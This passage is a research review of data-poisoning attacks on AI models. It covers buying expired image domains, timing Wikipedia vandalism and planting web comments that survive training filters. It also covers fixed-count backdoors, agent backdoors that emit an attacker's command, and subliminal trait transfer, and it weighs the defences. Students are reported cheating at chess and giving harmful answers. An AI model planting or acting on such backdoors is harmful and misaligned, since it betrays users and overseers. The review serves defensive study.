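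This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how many people did this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning only an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, they chose 1,000 images with that word in the caption and replaced them with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered dataset gave the picture the false label in six of the ten cases. A second test used captions from images marked as unsafe, and a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures. Each set of 1,000 images made up 0.00025 percent of the dataset. Because the attack needed images with particular captions, the researchers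 budgeted $1,000 for domains rather than $60.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Their search was less thorough for LAION-400M. About 175 million of its images had changed since the release, across roughly four million domains, and they examined a few thousand of those domains.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which many developers use for training. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made during those minutes keeps the false text permanently. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, the English snapshot started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order. They could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would reach a particular article.

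The researchers combined their predictions with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors had reversed changes, and made no edits themselves. They conservatively estimated that 6.5 percent of well-timed false edits would have entered the snapshot. This figure is more useful as a success rate than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, which is how the paper presents it. To poison that share, an attacker would have to edit every article, and the researchers expect that limits on editing would prevent this. At a 6.5 percent success rate, getting 250 false articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits.

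Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest success rate was 25.3 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

### Hashes and randomised snapshots

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the keeper publishes a hash for each image, the download program can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This stops the attack as long as the image was not already poisoned when the keeper computed the hash.

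Checking hashes also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons, such as a site resizing them. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million with the original hash. Strict checking would discard the other 1.8 million, probably almost all harmless. A hash that ignores small changes would keep most of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

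After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, in the paper's words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

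For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a false edit would be copied only about 10 percent of the time. That is higher than 6.5 percent, but the lower figure rests on deliberately cautious assumptions. An attacker would have to act roughly an hour early, and about 32 percent of reversals took longer than that, so randomising might cut the attacker's success rate to about a third.

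The other suggestion was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that is reversed from 50 to 90 percent, so the snapshot would contain a fifth as much vandalism. Neither measure would catch a false statement that looks right to editors, and both are weaker on pages that few people watch.

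Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. The foundation has since built a new export system, and its download page marks the old snapshot files as deprecated. It built the new system to guarantee service levels, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker. The new exports still carry fixed dates, such as January 1, 2026, in an example that a user posted there. It is unclear whether the new system copies articles in a predictable order.

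### Following a comment through the filters

Wikipedia is a small part of what language models read. It makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, while 97 percent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether an attacker could reach training data by leaving comments on ordinary websites. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

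chance of inclusion = (page takes comments) × (comment survives extraction) × (page survives filtering)

They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. To avoid harming real sites, they edited only the copied pages, replacing existing comments with false ones written as questions and answers of 37.5 words on average. Then they ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract plain text from a page's code. It kept 71.9 percent of the comments.

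The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules, which reject pages for reasons such as blocked addresses, unsuitable length or too much repetition, passed 28.8 percent. A language filter that keeps only English passed 40.4 percent of those. A quality classifier then scored each remaining page against a threshold for its topic and passed 47.1 percent. Overall, 5.5 percent of pages passed all three filters. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

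The chance of inclusion is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.) Graf and colleagues set the target at 250 surviving documents, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives roughly 190,000 attempts:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
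| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

An "attempt" here means trying a crawled page, and most crawled pages don't accept comments. The attacker would therefore post only about 6,400 comments, which an automated campaign could easily do.

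Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents after filtering. To reach 0.13 percent, an attacker would also have to comment on every page in the crawl that takes comments.

The filters hardly distinguished false comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for the altered pages, a difference that the researchers do not consider significant. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a 37-word comment changes a page very little. It would also explain why survival did not significantly improve when the researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. The quality classifier does not check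 facts. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic.

### Why advertisements failed

Advertising networks also let strangers place content on other people's pages, so Graf and colleagues checked whether text could enter a training set this way. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills when someone opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page's code without running it, so they stay empty.

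Some crawlers run a page's code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages this way, most advertising slots filled, but 76 percent of them held a separate frame whose contents browsers isolate from the rest of the page. About 6 percent contained readable text, but this was topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, with nothing written by an advertiser. Browsers isolate frames for other reasons, but doing so also keeps advertisements out of training text. The study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a site's owner places directly, which may well survive extraction.

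### What survives machine rewriting

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages that had already passed the filters, by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

| Poison | Documents | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled answer after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
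| Repetition of the user's instructions after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger: the trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger: the answer | 300 | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting training text works well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, because the rewriting model removes the string as noise. It gives little protection against false claims in ordinary sentences, since a good paraphrase keeps their meaning, and it might even make them harder to spot by correcting their style.

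### Do the comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 of these into the data for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a language model on general text, at poison rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent. They followed this with *fine-tuning*, later training on smaller, chosen data, using chats and safety examples without poison.

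They tested each model on 20 other questions per pair. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to two answers with the companies' names swapped. Models trained on clean data preferred the favoured company 51 to 57 percent of the time. Poisoning raised this by the following number of percentage points:

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
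|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept 40 percent of the shift and the largest kept 14 percent. The pattern is less regular at a poison rate of 0.001 percent, and with so few test questions, differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

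The poison in these runs looked like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily catch. Plain text without speaker labels is the most natural form for a comment. At the highest poisoning rate, it worked almost as well as the transcripts before fine-tuning but had no effect on the largest model afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring. The test was also easy for the attacker, as in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, because the model only had to choose between two prepared answers.

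Before fine-tuning, the lowest poison rate had more effect on larger models. Their size may not be the cause, because the amount of training text was proportional to each model's parameter count. The largest model therefore trained on 20 times as many poisoned comments as the smallest, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of the number of poisoned comments.

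These runs also used far more than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. A rate of 0.001 percent is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length in the survival test. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to get through. Fewer might work, since 0.001 percent was the lowest rate tested, but the study does not show that 250 comments can change which company a model prefers. The figure of 250 comes from backdoors, whose triggers rarely survive rewriting.

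### How far to trust the estimate

The simulation probably makes posting look easier than it is. The researchers substituted false comments for existing ones, which had already got past the sites' spam filters and moderators. If only one false comment in ten got through, the attacker would have to post 64,000 comments instead of 6,400. Graf and colleagues successfully posted test comments on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85 percent of the pages with comments, but those copies used default settings and had no moderator. They acknowledge that real sites may have protections that a copied page does not show.

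HalfLife's count of comment pages also includes many that require an account, and only 23 percent accepted comments without one. An attacker who used only the pages that need no account would have to try about 820,000 crawled pages rather than 190,000, though he would post about the same number of comments. HalfLife also omits the chance that the crawler visits a page after the comment appears and before somebody deletes it.

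Other assumptions understate what the attacker could achieve. The estimate assumes he picks pages at random, but Dolma 3's filters are public, so he could test pages in advance and target those that pass. Choosing English pages would avoid most of the losses at the language filter. In languages with less text online, the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data.

All the filtering results come from one open pipeline. Commercial laboratories may crawl different pages and filter them more strictly, and they rarely publish the details, so 0.13 percent could be far too high or too low for their models. To estimate the figure for those models, the laboratories would have to run marked test pages through their own pipelines and report how many got through.

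Developers could also reduce the risk without knowing the exact figure. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments before filtering or judging them separately from the page. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. Removing all comments would be simplest, but it would also discard useful ones, such as readers' corrections to a faulty article. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. Since most comment pages run on WordPress, stricter default settings there would protect many sites at once, but they would also make it harder for honest readers to comment.

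## The 250-document experiment and what followed

The estimate that 6,400 web comments could plant a backdoor assumes that 250 surviving documents are enough. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data. In a 2024 experiment, Yiming Zhang and colleagues set that share at 0.1 percent. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same share means more documents. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If success depends on the share, larger models are safer, because the same number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of their training data.

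*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, which gave 24 combinations, and trained each combination three times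 with different random settings.

They chose a harmless behaviour to plant. After a trigger phrase, the model should write gibberish, and otherwise it should write normally. This can be measured during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the *perplexity* of its continuations:

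perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the continuation. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish consists of improbable tokens, so its perplexity is much higher. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

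With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, no model acquired a reliable backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poison rate was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

The poison rate was 0.0035 percent for the 600-million-parameter model. It was more than 20 times lower for the larger model, and the attack still worked.

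If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 poisoned documents raised its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the other models. The difference disappeared with 500 documents. In those runs, all four models developed the backdoor after reading very roughly 125 to 275 of the poisoned documents, although the larger models had read far more clean text by then.

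### Why clean text does not dilute a backdoor

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution.

By the same reasoning, the share should matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general, because clean examples then work against the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of their data was poisoned. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

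increase = C × e^a

where e is the poison rate. In the simplest theory, a is 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to e, but the error on clean text is nearly flat around its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance. Doubling the poison rate would then quadruple the damage. In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues can derive such a law mathematically, but only by making an assumption about how language models train that remains a hypothesis. They did not test backdoors, so their results do not conflict with the 250-document finding.

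### Mixture, order and fine-tuning

Repeatedly training a 13-billion-parameter model is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, even though those with lower poison rates had trained on more clean text.

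The way poisoned examples were distributed across training made some difference. Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the parameters once per batch. When many poisoned examples were in the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour, possibly because learning it requires a certain number of separate adjustments. In another test, which used entirely poisoned batches, the backdoor took four batches, or about 4,000 examples, to become strong. The number was about the same whether the poisoned batches came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or just before the end.

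The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Increasing the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. This worked more than 80 percent of the time once there were somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these results was

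attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100 percent. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the k needed for 80 percent success by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data. Clean data may even help the attacker, as *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found for one planted behaviour.

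The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, cut the number from 90 to 20. An attacker usually does not know this setting.

More complicated behaviours can take many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as an *agent*, a system that takes actions by issuing commands to other software, and planted a hidden action. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never reached 90 percent success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. That success rate became common at about 1,000. *SilentCall* concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. But its clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples,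 so this is a much weaker test than that of Souly and colleagues, who used a hundredfold range.

Other behaviours need very few poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten, or 1 percent of the fine-tuning data, were enough to plant biased content in a model's answers to one type of writing task. The average success rate across the models was 38.8 percent, below the 90 percent that *SilentCall* required. General capability scores changed by no more than one percentage point. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore stay steady as clean data grows and still differ a hundredfold between behaviours, partly because researchers define success differently.

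### How far the 250-document result extends

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors, and their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In its summary, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Previous research had found those behaviours harder to plant than gibberish output.

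According to the summary, attackers were limited more by the difficulty of getting any documents into the training data than by the number of documents. On this view, someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make the page longer. That may be too simple, since the Pythia tests suggest that concentrated poison is less effective. The effect of a longer page would depend on whether the developer splits long pages and spreads the pieces through training.

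### Whether a backdoor survives later training

The main 250-document experiment stopped before fine-tuning on example conversations and on people's preferences, so it does not show that a finished chatbot would still have the backdoor.

In smaller tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The language-switching behaviour faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia without poisoned data. They also tried a simple imitation of safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and the same kind of training brought Pythia's close to zero. However, these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know what the backdoor did might not have any such examples.

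Earlier research gives mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. As Souly and colleagues report, Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and found that they survived standard safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But Hubinger's group added them after pretraining and had full control of the data, which an outsider posting on the web would not have. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived both kinds of later training, while those that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

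One plausible explanation is that safety training removes backdoors whose behavior it contradicts. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which conflicts with a backdoor that makes it comply, but it teaches nothing about gibberish. Consistent with this explanation, clean preference training for harmlessness in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) deactivated a fine-tuning backdoor that made models give harmful answers. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning poisoned agents on ordinary, successful work only partly removed their backdoors. The attack success rate of a standard backdoor fell from 100 percent to 40 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent in a 3-billion-parameter one.

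### Poisoned pretraining in command-line agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a harmful backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, which operate a computer by typing text commands. This took three stages: fine-tuning on examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

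The planted action was a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's computer. The researchers checked whether the agents wrote this command in response to about 1,000 test prompts. They compared a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, with an ordinary-looking one that could occur naturally in a user's request. The agent answered every prompt 32 times. These are the averages of three training runs:

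| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: single try | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An agent with a 2 percent chance of writing the command on each independent try has a 48 percent chance (1 − 0.98³²) of writing it at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues justify allowing 32 tries by arguing that an agent may encounter the trigger many times across different users and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figures are a better guide to the risk in any one encounter.

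Fine-tuning on clean examples made the backdoor more visible. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command for 30 percent of the prompts after pretraining and 92 percent after fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning then barely changed the figure. The researchers attribute the increase to the model learning the format of a conversation with an agent, which it needed to act on what it had learned in pretraining. None of the clean training involved the trigger, so it was unlikely to remove the association.

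Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned one. After all the training, the poisoned and unpoisoned models were also about equally good at writing commands. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06 percent of tries. An agent without poisoned pretraining never wrote it, even with the trigger.

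### Larger models, or a fixed number of documents?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes more effective as models grow, which is different from claiming that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text and about 500,000 poisoned documents, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents changed. The results suggest that larger models are more susceptible to the same poison, but they do not show how a larger training set would affect the attack. Even the effect of model size is uncertain for individual models. With the ordinary trigger, results from the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24 to 84 percent.

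Half a million documents is also 2,000 times as many as 250. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to post nearly 13 million comments to get half a million into a training set.

The researchers tried smaller numbers too, but trained only one model for each combination. In five runs with 250 documents, which between them covered all three sizes and both triggers, the finished agents never wrote the attacker's command. The runs with the rare trigger and more documents gave these results:

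| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with the command, in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |

The three runs with 50,000 documents did not give similar results, so the count alone doesn't seem to determine success. Larger models also don't seem to be always easier to poison, since the 4-billion-parameter model did no worse than the one with 1.7 billion. But chance has a large effect. In the main experiment, three 4-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random settings ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent with the rare trigger. Several runs at each count would be needed to tell chance from a real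 pattern.

The failures with 250 documents do not directly contradict the earlier result. These documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much poisoned text as in the gibberish experiment. The closest match in amount of poisoned text is 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. With that amount, the command appeared for no more than 1.4 percent of prompts in any run. The behaviour was also more complicated, and the models had gone through clean training afterwards. The experiments cannot separate these causes, but they give no reason to think that 250 documents would be enough to plant a harmful action in a finished agent.

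This kind of poison would be difficult to filter out because the most effective documents were written as ordinary prose, and a filter that looks for text resembling agent conversations would miss them. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands before the computer runs them more practical, because the harmful command has to appear there whatever the trigger is. They also recommend restricting what the agent may do and asking a person to approve risky operations. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, likewise argues that the harm a backdoor can do depends on the agent's permissions. For example, an agent can't delete protected files if it isn't allowed to write to them. In evidence reviewed up to August 5, 2026, he found no publicly documented case in which a dormant backdoor had led to large-scale destruction.

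## Poisoned examples that look harmless and grow stronger when diluted

A reader could have spotted the poisoned examples in the 250-document study, because they contained gibberish, unexpected German or help with harmful requests. Other poisoned examples look harmless. For example, a language model can pick up another model's habits by training on lists of numbers that the other model generated, and in some experiments it picked them up only after researchers mixed in clean data.

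### Habits that pass through lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, named it *subliminal learning*, and published their paper in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with two small open models. The researchers told one copy of a model, the *teacher*, that it loved cats or some other animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second copy, the *student*, on 10,000 of the rest. They never told the student about the animal, but when they asked for its favourite, it often named the teacher's.

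Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 percent in this way. But the share was below 20 percent when they tested the same student without a system prompt or with a different one from that used in training.

More complicated behaviour can pass through numbers too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student was trained on data with no names or French in it, yet it answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name. They also steered a teacher into cheating at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

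In both cases, the researchers gave the student the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, as well as the written numbers. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, found that students given full probabilities could recover a teacher's trait almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while students given only the written text fell well short even with tens of thousands. An outsider who publishes a dataset normally supplies only the text, but a developer who trains one of its own models to imitate another can use the probabilities. Transfer through probabilities is therefore more likely to happen by accident than through an attack.

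### Why the two models must start out the same

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the activations can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it talk about cats. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes when it continues a number sequence. A student model trained on those sequences learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the numbers, and the vector also makes it express a liking for cats.

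The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote, almost nothing passed to the student. Undoing the student's shift along the vector it had learned removed more than half of the behaviour. Of 16 animals, the four whose vectors had no effect when added directly to the model also failed to pass to the student through the numbers.

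The explanation also accounts for the main restriction on subliminal learning, which is that it does not work between different models. Two different models represent cats by different vectors, so one model's number sequences do not lead the other to the same concept. Dubiński and colleagues report that in Cloud and colleagues' work, a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. An attacker can get around this restriction if he can download or query the model that his target will fine-tune, but not if the target is training a new model from scratch.

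### Clean data that makes the poison work

Souly and colleagues had challenged the assumption that clean data dilutes poison, and *Homeopathic Learning* reports cases where adding clean data makes the poison stronger. The name refers to homeopaths' claim that diluting a remedy strengthens it. In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular first name, the trigger. The researchers kept only lists of five to ten whole numbers and excluded 13 numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 666.

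A student trained on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, for prompts that contained a different name or no name. Trained on the mixture, the student answered everyday questions in German 72.0 percent of the time when the trigger name appeared, and never otherwise. With Google's Gemma 3, a model half the size, adding such lists raised the rate of German answers to prompts with the trigger name from 0 to 98.7 percent.

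The extra training steps that a larger dataset requires do not explain the result. A student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the mixture required, still never answered in German. A shortage of poisoned lists does not explain it either, because training on 100,000 of them without clean ones produced German in at most 4 percent of Qwen's responses.

The researchers also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The student never answered in German when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned. It did so most often, 58.7 percent of the time, when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned. In a second set of runs, it answered in German only 36.7 percent of the time at that poison rate, and the peak came when 35 percent of the lists were poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

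The same method can transmit harmful behaviour. In one test, the teacher was trained to be hostile whenever the trigger name appeared. After a student was trained on 300,000 poisoned lists alone, 13.5 percent of its responses to that name were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. With the most effective mixture of poisoned and clean lists, also 300,000 in total, the figure was 74.6 percent. When the original model wrote the clean lists instead of the teacher, it fell to 33.6 percent, so an attacker would do best to supply the clean data as well.

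### Birds, cheating and handwritten digits

The effect does not require subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poison was 600 examples that each contained the trigger name, asked for the name of a bird, and gave an obsolete one from an 1838 book. Clean examples made the same request with other names in place of the trigger, and gave bird names from the book that are still in use. When the trigger name appeared, adding 20,000 clean examples raised the share of Qwen's answers to general questions that sounded as if they came from the 19th century from 8.1 to 71.9 percent.

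A language model judged these answers leniently. One of the researchers checked 220 of the Gemma answers that this judge had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5 percent. Many of the others contained old-fashioned fragments, which also appeared only with the trigger name, so the effect is real but smaller than the headline figure.

A third experiment concerned *inoculation prompting*, a safety technique some developers use to try to limit the damage from training examples that show *reward hacking*. Reward hacking is satisfying the letter of a test while missing its purpose, for example by filling a definition with keywords because the grader counts them. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to these examples that openly asks for the bad behaviour. Developers hope the model will then misbehave only when asked.

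After training on 970 reward-hacking examples with such an instruction, Qwen gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers under a normal system prompt, the figure rose to 15.7 percent. In one answer, the model told a worried relative to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. Under the normal prompt, only 4.5 percent of answers were misaligned. The instruction meant to contain the behaviour had become its trigger, although the increase is modest and slightly inflated by reporting each run at its best checkpoint.

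The last experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The researchers tested the classifier on patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had not poisoned. It classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, that figure rose to 60.5 percent. Adding correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 percent.

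Without the clean pictures, the backdoor still worked almost every time on patched pictures of 0 to 4, but the classifier also classified 83.5 percent of *unpatched* pictures of 0 to 4 as 7, a fault that any ordinary test would reveal. Adding the clean pictures removed this fault and left the backdoor in place.

### How the trigger gets the credit

*Homeopathic Learning* offers a simple regression as a possible explanation. It divides the credit for the German answers between two features of a prompt, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger name. Let t be the credit for the task and g the credit for the trigger. A poisoned example has both features and a target of 1, while a clean one has only the task and a target of 0. With p poisoned and n clean examples, fitting chooses the t and g that minimise

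p × (1 − t − g)² + n × t² + 50 × t² + 1,500 × g²

The last two terms are a penalty for departing from the original model. The researchers chose the values 50 and 1,500 for illustration. Crediting the trigger costs more because they assume that the model represents a single name much more weakly than the whole task. For 5,000 poisoned lists, the solution is as follows:

| Clean lists added | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger |
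|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
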